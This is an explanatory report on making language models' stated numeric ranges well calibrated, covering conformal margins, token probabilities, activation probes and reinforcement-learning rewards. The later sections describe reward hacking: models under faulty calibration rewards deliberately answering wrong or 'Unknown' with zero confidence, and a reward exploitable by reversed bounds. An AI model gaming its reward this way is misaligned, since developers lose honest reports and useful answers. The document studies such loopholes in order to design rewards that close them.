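Suppose an assistant gave 80% ranges for the first-year subscriber counts of ten newsletters, and only five of the ranges contained the actual count. People and models tend to misjudge such counts by a multiple rather than a fixed amount, so the table shows each miss as a ratio.

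| Assistant's 80% range | True count | Miss ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 400 to 1,600 | 800 | 0.5 |
| 300 to 1,000 | 600 | 0.6 |
| 2,000 to 6,000 | 4,200 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 to 4,000 | 1,250 | 0.8 |
| 100 to 500 | 450 | 0.9 |
| 200 to 900 | 1,080 | 1.2 |
| 600 to 2,500 | 400 | 1.5 |
| 500 to 2,000 | 250 | 2.0 |
| 150 to 600 | 1,500 | 2.5 |
| 50 to 300 | 1,800 | 6.0 |

The correction takes four steps.

1. For each newsletter, divide the lower bound by the count and the count by the upper bound, and keep the larger result. A ratio above 1 means that the count fell outside the range.
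2. Sort the ratios from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply the stated level by the number of questions plus one, and round up. Here 0.8 × 11 is 8.8, which rounds up to 9, so the margin is the ninth smallest ratio, 2.5.
4. Divide the lower bound of every new range by 2.5, and multiply the upper bound by 2.5.

If the assistant gives "500 to 2,000" for the next newsletter, the corrected range is 200 to 5,000. For quantities where errors don't scale with size, the developer can follow the same steps using distances, subtracting the margin from the lower bound and adding it to the upper one. Epstein and colleagues did this with the exponents.

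The method works because, if the new newsletter comes from the same source as the other ten, its miss ratio is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the combined order. The corrected range contains the count if the new ratio is no larger than the ninth smallest of the original ten, which has a 9 in 11 chance, or 82%. Romano and colleagues prove in general that coverage is at least the stated level and, if there are no ties, exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration questions. The proof requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new questions is equally likely. If the original ranges are too wide, the margin is below 1 and narrows them.

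The 82% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With only ten questions, the true coverage of later ranges would be between about 61% and 96% for nine calibration sets in ten. Ten questions are also too few for a stated level of 95%. At that level, the third step calls for the eleventh smallest of ten ratios, which Barber and colleagues define as infinite, so the range would be unlimited. A finite margin requires at least 19 questions at the 95% level and 99 at the 99% level.

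### What the correction gained on FermiEval

After the correction, all three models' coverage was close to the stated level, and their interval scores improved. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Stated level | Original ranges | Corrected ranges | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.3 | 21.9 | 25% |
| 95% | 59.5 | 43.0 | 28% |
| 99% | 292.7 | 118.8 | 59% |

Epstein and colleagues report an average reduction at the 99% level of 59.4% in their results section, which agrees with their table, but 54% in their abstract. The 54% figure matches only GPT-4o-mini, since the reductions for Claude and Grok were 62% and 61%.

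The large gain at 99% mostly reflects how bad the original ranges were. The team kept only questions with answers between 10^−100 and 10^100. Someone who gave that entire span as the range for every question would never miss and would score exactly 200, which is better than any of the three models' original ranges scored at that level. The corrected ranges beat 200, but a score of 119 still allows ranges that span dozens of powers of ten. If all 500 training questions were used for calibration, the margin at the 99% level was the fifth-largest miss among them, so a handful of badly misunderstood questions would have set the width of every range.

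### When the guarantee doesn't apply

The guarantee is an average over questions, so it can hide the uneven coverage described in the first section. It also depends on the mix of questions. In an example from *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), ranges contain the truth 99% of the time in a group that makes up 90% of the tasks and 59% of the time in the rest, so overall coverage is 95%. If half the tasks came from the harder group, the same ranges would contain the truth only 79% of the time.

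Correia and Louizos (2025) point out in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* that exchangeability is hard to verify and often fails in practice. It is especially doubtful for an assistant, which may get a homework question about pennies and then a business question about newsletters. Its users also ask about different things after an election or a market crash.

Developers can correct for a changed mix of questions if they know how it has changed. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) does this by giving more weight to the calibration questions that have become more common. In the example, each hard question would count five times as much as before, because their share has risen from 10% to 50%. A developer can estimate such weights from a large set of new questions without knowing the answers, so the method is fairly practical for an assistant with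 many users.

Reweighting past cases to match the current mix of questions doesn't help when the answers themselves change, for example because a social media platform stops showing links to newsletters. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) instead gives recent cases more weight, and proves that this limits the loss of coverage when conditions drift. For an assistant, though, the answers to recent cases are the least likely to be known yet. A new version of the model also makes errors of a different size, so each version needs its own calibration.

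### Margins that suit the range

A uniform margin widens good ranges as much as bad ones. If the assistant knows a newsletter well and correctly says "950 to 1,050", dividing the low end by 2.5 and multiplying the high end by 2.5 turns this into 380 to 2,625.

One alternative is to widen each range in proportion to its own width. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*. They asked 11 models to estimate 400 population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. For each model and dataset, the team set aside 30% of the answers for calibration, divided each error by the width of the model's range, and used these ratios to choose a multiplier. In most cases, the adjusted ranges for the remaining questions contained the true value close to 95% of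 the time.

The multipliers were typically between 2 and 5. The formula extends the new range on each side of the best guess by the multiplier times the full original width, so the corrected ranges were typically 4 to 10 times as wide as the originals, not 2 to 5 times as Hobor and colleagues describe. They also recommend at least 15 calibration questions per group, but a finite margin at the 95% level requires at least 19.

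Proportional widening keeps narrow ranges fairly narrow, which is right only if the model gives narrower ranges when its estimates are more accurate. A narrow range that misses the true value stays fairly narrow too. A range of zero width never widens, and the FermiEval prompt told models to give such a range, a single power of ten, when they were sure enough of it. The quality of the starting ranges therefore matters even with a coverage guarantee. In a simulation where some outcomes varied much more than others, Romano and colleagues reached about 91% coverage both with a fixed margin around a best guess, which gave an average width of 2.91, and with ranges already fitted to each case, which averaged 1.99.

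A developer can also set separate margins for the two bounds, which suits models whose upper bounds are too low more often than their lower bounds are too high. For the ten newsletters, each side may then miss only 10% of the time, so each margin is the largest ratio on its side. The lower margin is 2 and the upper margin is 6, so "500 to 2,000" becomes 250 to 12,000. Separate margins need a larger calibration set, because the upper margin here depends entirely on one newsletter whose result was six times its upper bound.

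### Token probabilities and repeated answers

A developer can try to get a better range from the model's own probabilities instead of correcting the range it writes. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If each digit is a token, the probability of "12" is the probability of "1", times the probability of "2" after "1", times the probability that the number then ends. *LLM Processes* (2024) includes that last step to distinguish 12 from 120, and builds a whole distribution this way.

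Epstein and colleagues tried a simpler version with GPT-4o-mini. They asked for one whole-number exponent and read the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. Starting with the most probable exponent, they added up the probabilities until the total reached the stated confidence level, then used the lowest and highest exponents they had counted as the range.

| Stated level | Coverage, written range | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, written range | Score, token probabilities | Score, written range plus margin |
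|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

Correcting the ranges with token probabilities brought coverage much closer to the stated level. At the 90% level, however, it made the interval score worse, because the added penalty for wider ranges was larger than the reduction in the penalty for misses. The conformal margin gave the best score at every level.

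Token probabilities are also becoming harder to get. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message according to which reasoning models don't support them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a user of Google's forum reports that these models don't return them either. Even a company with full access to its own model has two other problems. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the training that turns a model into an assistant can make token probabilities less calibrated. Also, once a model has reasoned its way to "about 1,000 subscribers", the probabilities of the next tokens mostly reflect that it is about to write 1,000. To recover its uncertainty, the developer would have to average over many separate chains of reasoning.

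Asking the same question many times and taking quantiles of the answers does this without access to probabilities. Apart from cost, the drawback is that the spread measures only the model's consistency. If 100 replies all give the same outdated population for a city, the resulting range has no width and is still wrong. Sampling therefore works better as a starting point for a conformal correction than on its own. *CP-LLM* combines the two for time series, and when conditions drift it uses a variant that keeps adjusting the ranges as new outcomes arrive. Across four models and five datasets, this brought coverage much closer to the stated level.

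Requesting several estimates in one reply takes less computation than asking for each separately, but the model writes each one after seeing the others, so they aren't independent samples. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) gives an example in which a model put the probability of a statement at 2%. When asked for five weighted estimates, it gave figures from 0.5% to 5%, averaging 1.9%. Across problems where the right probability could be calculated, asking for weights as well as estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Jhang tested probabilities rather than ranges, so the result is only a reason for caution with numeric estimates.

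### Reading the distribution from inside the model

A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, also contain information about its uncertainty. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (ICLR, 2026), Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gave Llama-2-7B series of numbers to continue and sampled 100 continuations of each. They then used the pinball loss to train a probe, a small separate network, to predict seven quantiles of those samples from the activations alone.

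On artificial series, the probe's 90% ranges contained about 91% of the model's samples. On real series, they contained 88.5% when the probe had been trained on other series from the same datasets, 82.1% when the datasets were new to it, and 67.7% when it had been trained only on artificial series. Like a conformal margin, a probe loses coverage on data unlike the data used to train or calibrate it.

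These percentages measure how well the probe predicts the model's answers, not how often those answers are right. If the model's ranges were too narrow, the probe's would be too. The probe's main benefit is speed. For guessing the next number in a series, one reading of the activations was about as accurate as averaging 20 to 25 sampled answers.

Training a probe on true answers could do more. *Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025) found that a simple linear model, trained on a language model's activations with only a few dozen true values, estimated figures such as county unemployment more accurately than the language model's written answers. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a forecast would prove correct, and the probes were much better calibrated than the models' stated confidence.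 Those forecasts were short answers such as names, so the study doesn't show that the same would work for ranges, but it gives some reason to train a probe like Piskorz's on true outcomes instead of on the model's own samples.

### What an assistant can use in conversation

Better prompts are the easiest remedy to apply, because they need neither a calibration set nor special access to the model. Soll and Klayman found that people give better ranges when they answer a separate question for each bound. The nearest test on language models is in *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark of 178 statistics mentioned in the previous section. One prompt asked for five percentiles and explained the outer ones, for example that the true value had only a 5% chance of being below the lowest. The others asked for the parameters of a distribution, or for a mean and a standard deviation.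 The choice of prompt made no important difference for either GPT-4o or o4-mini. However, the models gave all five percentiles in one reply, so asking for each bound separately might still help.

Conformal correction is the strongest option for a repeated task whose answers soon become known, such as forecasting a shop's weekly sales. In open conversation, the assistant can't build a calibration set for each new subject, and users rarely report the true answer. Its developer could still calibrate on broad kinds of question in advance, such as populations, prices and audience sizes, and give the assistant a multiplier for each. This would remove much of the consistent overprecision, although the formal guarantee wouldn't extend to unusual questions. The developer could also sample many replies, or use a probe, when a number matters enough to justify the extra work. A user with only a chat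 window can do little more than repeat the question in several new conversations and distrust the range if the answers disagree.

The developer can also correct the stated probability instead of the range. The assistant's 80% ranges for the ten newsletters contained the count half the time, so "500 to 2,000, with about a 50% chance" would be a fair report for the next newsletter. Like adding a margin, this correction assumes that new questions resemble the old ones, but it leaves the range as narrow as it was. It would also suit the FermiEval models, whose ranges had roughly a 60% to 65% chance of containing the answer whatever level the prompt asked for.

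## Which training rewards make honest quantiles the best report?

Correcting a model's ranges after it replies does not change the model. A developer can also use reinforcement learning to train the model to set better ranges. The model answers each training question several times, and a program gives each reply, or rollout, a score called the reward. The training algorithm then makes replies with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. Over many questions with known answers, the model shifts towards the kind of reply that gets the highest reward on average, so it will learn to report honest quantiles only if they have the highest expected reward.

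### What common rewards teach

The simplest reward for a numeric answer is one point if the number is close enough to the truth and nothing otherwise. Suppose the model's belief about the newsletter's first-year subscriber count is lognormal, with a median of 1,000 and a log standard deviation of 1. If "close enough" means within 10% of the true count, the best reply is 995, which earns the point 8% of the time. If it means within 100 subscribers, the best reply is 381, which earns the point 13% of the time. In both cases the model gains nothing by adding a range or expressing doubt, so it learns to give one confident number.

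Penalizing the squared error makes the mean, 1,649, the best single number to report. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, note that this reward also penalizes variation between rollouts, so sampling many replies from the trained model may reveal less of its uncertainty.

Many assistants also learn from human ratings, usually through a reward model, a network trained to predict which replies people prefer. Most of Yaniv and Foster's respondents preferred a narrow, wrong range for the number of UN members to a wide, correct one. Raters with the same preference would teach an assistant to give ranges that are too narrow, but nobody seems to have tested this directly by varying the width of the ranges in an assistant's replies.

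The closest evidence concerns words and confidence scores. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model scored plain statements 4.03 on average, statements with added expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Human raters showed no preference for added certainty but marked down hedging. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), researchers attached different confidence scores to identical replies. Reward models gave higher scores to the versions with higher stated confidence, whether or not people had originally preferred that reply.

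Raters would therefore probably prefer "1,000" to "perhaps 1,000, but I'm not sure". They might penalize "278 to 3,602" less, because a range adds information as well as doubt, and Gaertig and Simmons found that people followed advice slightly more when it came with a range. A developer could easily test this by showing raters the same reply with ranges of different widths. Without such a test, letting ratings determine the width would be unwise.

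### Correctness minus a Brier penalty

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer and a confidence in it, using a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The reward is

(1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − (confidence − the same 1 or 0)²

The squared term is the Brier score, also called the quadratic score. An answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99 if correct and −0.81 if wrong. A wrong answer given with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

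This reward might seem to invite a trick. A model could give an answer that is certainly wrong, state a confidence of zero and avoid the penalty altogether. Damani and colleagues prove that the trick doesn't pay. If an answer has a probability p of being correct and the model states a confidence of q, the expected reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when q equals p. An honest model then earns p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the best reply is the answer most likely to be correct, with its true probability. A deliberately wrong answer earns 0, which is never better.

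The proof fails if the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score. An honest model that is 50% sure would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so it would do better to answer wrongly on purpose with a confidence near zero, which earns about 0. The log score's penalty has no upper limit, so no fixed bonus for correctness can always outweigh it. Damani and colleagues therefore require a bounded score and a bonus large enough to match.

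They tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were correct.

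| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained on correctness alone was wrong 37% of the time on HotpotQA and 46% of the time elsewhere, and its calibration error was the same as if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer. RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error on familiar questions, with little or no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions it removed about half, leaving an average calibration error of 21 percentage points. On mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 0.26 with the correctness reward to 0.10 with RLCR.

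RLCR doesn't transfer directly to ranges, because it has no term for width. If "correct" meant the range contained the true count, the model would earn the full point by answering "0 to 10 billion subscribers" with 100% confidence. If "correct" meant a single number was within 10% of the true count, the best reply would be "995, with 8% confidence". That reply is honest, but it wouldn't show the newsletter's owner how far off the number might be.

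### When does it pay to answer wrongly?

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards are "non-hackable" when a correct answer with confidence c receives f(c) and a wrong one receives g(c). A non-hackable reward meets three requirements: more confidence must raise the reward for correct answers and lower it for wrong ones, honest confidence must be the best report, and an honest model's expected reward must be higher when its answer is more likely to be correct.

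The condition has two parts. First, honesty requires that c × f′(c) + (1 − c) × g′(c) = 0, where f(c) is the reward for a correct answer at confidence c and g(c) is the reward for a wrong one, with f rising and g falling. Second, a correct answer must earn a higher reward than a wrong one at the same confidence. The expected reward of an honest model, c × f(c) + (1 − c) × g(c), then rises with c, because the first part makes its slope f(c) − g(c). Since f rises and g falls, a developer only has to check the second part at the lowest confidence the model can state.

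RLCR just meets the condition, because correct and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. Doubling the Brier penalty breaks it, since a correct answer with zero confidence then earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. So a bounded score can still fail if its weight is too large. With the doubled penalty, a model that is less than 50% sure gets a higher expected reward by deliberately answering wrong. With the log score at full weight, the threshold is 65%.

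Tan and colleagues tested whether models would find these loopholes. The table shows how accurate Qwen 2.5 (3B) was after training on a version of HotpotQA with some of the sources removed.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
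| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if it gave up when it was unsure. Late in training, some replies were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. On one set of mathematics problems, DeepMath, accuracy fell to almost zero under both faulty rewards. On another, BigMath, the doubled penalty did almost no harm, even though the model got only a third of the hard problems right. Models therefore do not always learn to exploit a loophole in the reward.

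Passing the test doesn't guarantee good training either. One of the non-hackable rewards, a hybrid of the Brier and log scores, cut accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%. Rewards with the same best report can also produce different errors, because training never quite reaches it. Tan and colleagues built rewards that penalize slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, and others that do the reverse. Models trained on the first kind tended to be more overconfident than models trained on the second.

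### A reward for stated quantiles

For a numeric estimate, the developer can ask for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles and set the reward to minus the sum of their pinball losses. Each expected loss is lowest at the true quantile, so an assistant whose percentiles are 193, 1,000 and 5,180 does best by reporting them. The expected reward for that report is −984, compared with −1,220 for "500, 1,000, 2,000".

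A reward based on pinball loss needs no bonus for correctness. In RLCR, the model predicts whether its own answer is correct, so it can make the prediction easy by choosing a bad answer. When it estimates how many people subscribe to a newsletter, it can't change the number it is predicting. Pinball loss could also help correct most models' current tendency to set upper bounds too low. On a logarithmic scale, a 95th percentile that is too low by a factor of 1.35 adds about 0.0055 to the expected loss, while one that is too high by the same factor adds only 0.0040. By Tan and colleagues' reasoning, imperfect training should therefore be more likely to leave the upper bound slightly too high than too low.

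Raw pinball losses are awkward for training, however, because large quantities and freak outcomes dominate them. The obvious remedies change the best report.

| Change to the reward | Best "5th percentile" | Best "median" | Best "95th percentile" | Chance that the outer two contain the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 193 | 1,000 | 5,180 | 90% |
| Divide the loss by the true count | 71 | 368 | 1,906 | 74% |
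| Cap the interval score at 3,000 | 158 | 1,000 | 1,208 | 54% |
| Take logarithms before scoring | 193 | 1,000 | 5,180 | 90% |

**Dividing the error by the true value** favors reports that are too low, as discussed in the section on scoring rules. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that the best single number under percentage error is the median of a different distribution, whose density is proportional to the original density divided by the outcome. For a lognormal belief, this multiplies every quantile by e^(−s²), where s is the log standard deviation. The distortion is therefore worst when uncertainty is large, which is when an honest range matters most. If the honest median is 1,000, the "median" that scores best is 990 when s is 0.1, a barely noticeable change, but 368 when s is 1 and 18 when s is 2.

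Dividing by the model's own estimate distorts the report in the opposite direction and makes 2,718 the best single number. A divisor fixed in advance, such as the typical count for newsletters in an earlier year, does not cause this distortion. Scaled scores are common. Bracher and colleagues note that the M4 and M5 forecasting competitions used scaled versions of the interval score and the pinball loss.

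Capping the loss would teach a model to gamble on narrow ranges whenever it was very uncertain. This is easiest to see with the interval score, which is 20 times the combined pinball loss of the two bounds. The honest range is 4,987 wide, so with a cap of 3,000 it gets the worst possible score whatever the count is. The range "500 to 2,000" scores 1,500 when it contains the count and can never score worse than the honest range. Its expected score is about 2,190. The best report is narrower still and misses almost half the time.

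**Taking logarithms** before computing the pinball loss keeps honest quantiles the best report. Gneiting's more general rule is that, under mild conditions, the scores that reward an honest quantile are exactly the pinball losses computed after some non-decreasing transformation. Bosse and colleagues add that if a quantity's standard deviation grows in proportion to its mean, the expected log-scale score is about the same for large quantities as for small ones.

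Gneiting's rule also lets the developer limit the loss safely, by capping the numbers instead of the score. The developer can treat any report or outcome above 10 million as 10 million and any below 1 as 1, and then take logarithms. The total loss for three quantiles then never exceeds about 24, and honest reports still do best. The limits have to lie beyond any values that matter, because the reward can't distinguish between reports outside them.

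### Dividing by the spread within a group

A reward that makes honest quantiles the best report can lose that property inside the training algorithm. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training models to reason, takes each rollout's reward, subtracts the average reward across the group of rollouts for the same question, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average is harmless, but the standard deviation depends on the outcome, so dividing by it gives some outcomes less influence than they should have.

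Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model's forecasts cluster around 70%. The rollouts' rewards are spread 7/3 times as widely if the event doesn't happen as if it does. Dividing by the spread therefore gives the less likely outcome less weight in training. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in large groups, this pulls the forecasts towards a distorted probability, in which each outcome's true probability is divided by the spread of rewards under that outcome. Here the distorted probability is 84%. Once the forecasts reach 84%, it rises to 93%, and once they reach 93%, it rises to 97%.

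Bereket and Leskovec (2025) observed this runaway effect in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. In a simulation with 20 kinds of question, GRPO drove the forecasts to 1% or 99%, the most extreme values available, depending on which side of 50% the true probability lay. They also trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. Calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it, while accuracy barely differed (67% with, 68% without), so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Ye and colleagues note that with more than two possible outcomes, the distortion may sharpen, flatten or shift the forecast.

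For quantiles, the distortion depends on how many of them share a reward. The pinball loss for the 95th percentile should push the report up 19 times as hard when the count is above it as it pushes down when the count is below. But the rollouts' rewards are also 19 times as far apart when the count is above. Dividing by their spread cancels the factor of 19, and the reported 95th percentile falls to the median. Adding other quantiles to the same reward weakens this effect. The table assumes log-scale scoring and large groups of rollouts whose reports differ only slightly, by similar ratios at each quantile.

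| Quantiles scored together | Report that GRPO favors | What the report really is |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile only | 1,000 | The median |
| 5th and 95th | 591 and 1,691 | A 40% range |
| 5th, 50th and 95th | 271, 1,000 and 3,695 | An 81% range with the right median |

The same problem is worse in small groups. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that with two rollouts, the division preserves which reward was higher but not by how much. Under the interval score, the range "500 to 2,000" beats the honest 90% range about 65% of the time. Its losses in the other 35% are very large, but their size would no longer affect training.

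Developers can fix this by subtracting the group's average and skipping the division, as Tan and colleagues did in their experiments. Ye and colleagues prove that the expected update then points in the right direction. Skipping the division also helps with continuous rewards such as pinball loss. These rewards barely differ when all the rollouts give nearly the same range, and *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) warns that dividing by a tiny spread magnifies noise. The division does put questions with large and small answers on a common scale, but taking logarithms achieves much of the same effect without favoring any outcome.

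### Unreadable replies and crossed quantiles

Some rollouts won't contain three readable numbers, and the program has to give them a reward too. A default of zero would teach the model to write unreadable replies, because pinball losses make every readable reply's reward zero or negative. In *GPU Forecasters* (2026), a model that predicts how fast programs will run does get zero for an unreadable forecast, but its readable forecasts never get less than zero.

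A moderate penalty for unreadable replies isn't safe either. On the log scale, an honest report of the three quantiles has an expected reward of about −0.61 times the log standard deviation. If unreadable replies earned −1, the model would answer the newsletter question properly, but it would earn more on average by writing nonsense whenever its log standard deviation was above 1.65. It would abandon the hardest questions, as the models that answered "Unknown" did.

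The reward for an unreadable reply should therefore be no higher than the lowest reward a readable reply can earn. Bereket and Leskovec gave unreadable replies the lowest reward any permitted forecast could earn. With the limits of 1 and 10 million described above, a reward of −25 would do the same for quantiles. Ye and colleagues prove that a penalty for bad formatting leaves the best forecast unchanged, as long as the model can forecast as well as possible while following the format.

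The model may also report a 5th percentile above its 95th, which pinball loss already penalizes heavily. If 1,500 people subscribe, swapping the honest bounds raises their combined loss from 249 to 4,738. The program can treat crossed quantiles as unreadable without discouraging honesty, because honest quantiles never cross. Sorting them before scoring would be more lenient, but training would then not reward the model for labeling its bounds correctly for users.

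If the developer caps only the penalty for a miss, the model can exploit the reward by giving a lower bound that exceeds the upper one. With a lower bound of 10 million and an upper bound of 1, the width is almost minus 10 million, so a program that subtracts the lower bound from the upper one without checking their order would give the model an enormous reward for an absurd reply.

### How to reward usefulness

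A developer who worries that the assistant will give uselessly wide ranges might add a bonus for narrowness. Suppose the bonus doubles the penalty for width in the interval score. The best range then leaves a 10% chance that the count is above it and a 10% chance that the count is below it, instead of 5% each. The assistant will report "278 to 3,602" and call it a 90% range, although it is an 80% range. If users would rather have 80% ranges, the developer should ask for the 10th and 90th percentiles and label them correctly.

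In *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?*, Ye, Gong and colleagues (2026) rewarded narrow intervals when training a model that reads tables of data and gives confidence intervals. They balanced that reward with the weighted interval score and penalties for wrong coverage, lopsided misses, severe undercoverage and needless width. On four sets of tests, the model's 95% intervals contained the true value between 95.3% and 96.5% of the time. But the model learned from the reward only how to mix three ready-made distributions, which left it little room to exploit a flaw. An assistant that writes its own bounds has far more freedom, and a reward with six terms and adjustable weights would be hard to check for loopholes.

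Pinball loss already rewards narrowness that comes from knowledge. *AlphaBet* divides a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap, due to evidence it didn't find, and a reporting gap, due to misstating what its evidence supports. For the newsletter, learning the size of the owner's mailing list halves the log standard deviation and improves the expected reward from −0.61 to −0.30. An assistant that can ask or search during training therefore has a reason to do so. If it asks too often, the developer can deduct a small fixed amount, say 0.05, for each question. It will then ask only when the answer is likely to improve its reward by more than that, and honest quantiles remain the best report of whatever it has learned.

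The developer can also give more weight to the quantiles that users act on. If many users are ordering stock, the 90th percentile could count three times as much as the others. Each expected loss is still lowest at the true quantile, so honest quantiles remain the best report under any positive weights that the developer fixes before the outcome is known.

Human ratings can still help with the wording. Raters could compare two replies that contain the same quantiles, one as a list of percentiles and the other as "about 1,000, with an 80% chance of being between 280 and 3,600". This lets them reward the clearer reply without rewarding a narrower range. The assistant would learn from the ratings which quantiles to show and how to explain them, but would learn their values only from outcomes.

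## What happened when language models were trained on such rewards?

No published run seems to have used an interval score or pinball loss as the reward for training a language model to state quantiles or ranges in words, although a limited search could have missed one. The nearest attempts produced quantiles outside the written reply. In *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*, Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues (2025) replaced the part of the model that writes text with a layer that outputs several quantiles, and trained it on pinball loss. Piskorz and colleagues also trained their probe on pinball loss. The evidence on reinforcement learning comes from models that gave single numbers, probabilities for a few bins, or probabilities of events.

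### Scoring several guesses as one distribution

The usual rewards, which *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) reviews, score each reply on its own. In May 2026, Park and colleagues published an alternative for numeric questions, called Distribution-Aware Reward (DAR). The model still answers with one number, but the program collects 12 rollouts for each question and treats them as 12 equally likely values. It scores this distribution with the CRPS, which for a set of guesses equals

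average distance from a guess to the true value − ½ × average distance between two guesses

Lower values are better. The first term favors guesses close to the true value, and the second favors guesses that differ from one another. The second average covers all ordered pairs, including each guess paired with itself.

DAR also rewards each rollout individually, by the amount the CRPS worsens when that rollout is removed from the set. In Park and colleagues' example, the true value is 5 and the guesses are 3, 4 and 8. The guesses are 2 away from the truth on average. Half the average distance between guesses, counting each guess's zero distance from itself, is 1.11. Subtracting this from 2 gives a CRPS of 0.89.

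| Guess | Squared error | CRPS without this guess | Credit | Credit minus the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.11 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.36 | +0.08 |
| 8 | 9 | 1.25 | 0.36 | +0.08 |

A reward based on squared error would make 8 less likely, because it is the guess farthest from the truth. DAR makes 8 more likely, because it is the only guess above the truth. It makes 3 less likely, because 3 adds little when 4 already covers values just below the truth. A model that answered only 3 or 4 would seem more certain than it should be.

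However, DAR rewards a spread slightly narrower than the model's actual uncertainty. The formula pairs each guess with itself, which adds zeros to the second average, so with 12 rollouts it underestimates the spread by a twelfth. Park and colleagues acknowledge this bias and note that it shrinks with more rollouts. With 12, the distribution with the best expected score is squeezed towards the median, and its 90% range is really an 82.5% range. For the newsletter, that range would be 258 to 3,882 instead of 193 to 5,180. A developer can remove the bias by averaging only over pairs of different guesses.

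Park and colleagues also keep GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which lets them use the same settings for tasks with different units. This division probably narrows the spread of guesses further. If a large group of guesses is spread evenly over an interval, the credits vary about four times as much when the true value is at the edge of the interval as in the middle, so dividing by that variation gives surprising outcomes too little weight.

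### Better estimates, but still too little spread

Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on five real datasets. In two, the model reads a program and predicts its running time on a graphics chip or its memory use. In the other three, it reads a text description of a molecule and predicts a chemical property. They compared DAR with supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce the right number, and with reinforcement learning on squared error. Each final estimate was the average of 32 replies.

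| Test | Measure | Supervised | Squared-error reward | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | Rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Memory use | Rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Solubility in water | Typical error (lower is better) | 0.881 | 0.878 | 0.871 |
| Hydration energy | Typical error (lower is better) | 2.755 | 2.561 | 2.360 |
| Lipophilicity | Typical error (lower is better) | 0.820 | 0.822 | 0.776 |

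DAR gave the best estimates on all five tests, although its lead on solubility was not statistically significant. DAR may have done well partly because guesses above and below the true value cancel out when averaged. A specialised chemistry model that uses the molecules' three-dimensional structure was still clearly more accurate on all three properties.

Before measuring calibration, the team rescaled every method's spread, a correction after the fact like those in the section on correcting ranges. The coverage of DAR's 90% ranges was then off by 3 percentage points on average, compared with 15 for supervised training and 42 for the squared-error reward. This shows that a developer can turn the spread of DAR's replies into good ranges, but not that the replies had the right spread before rescaling.

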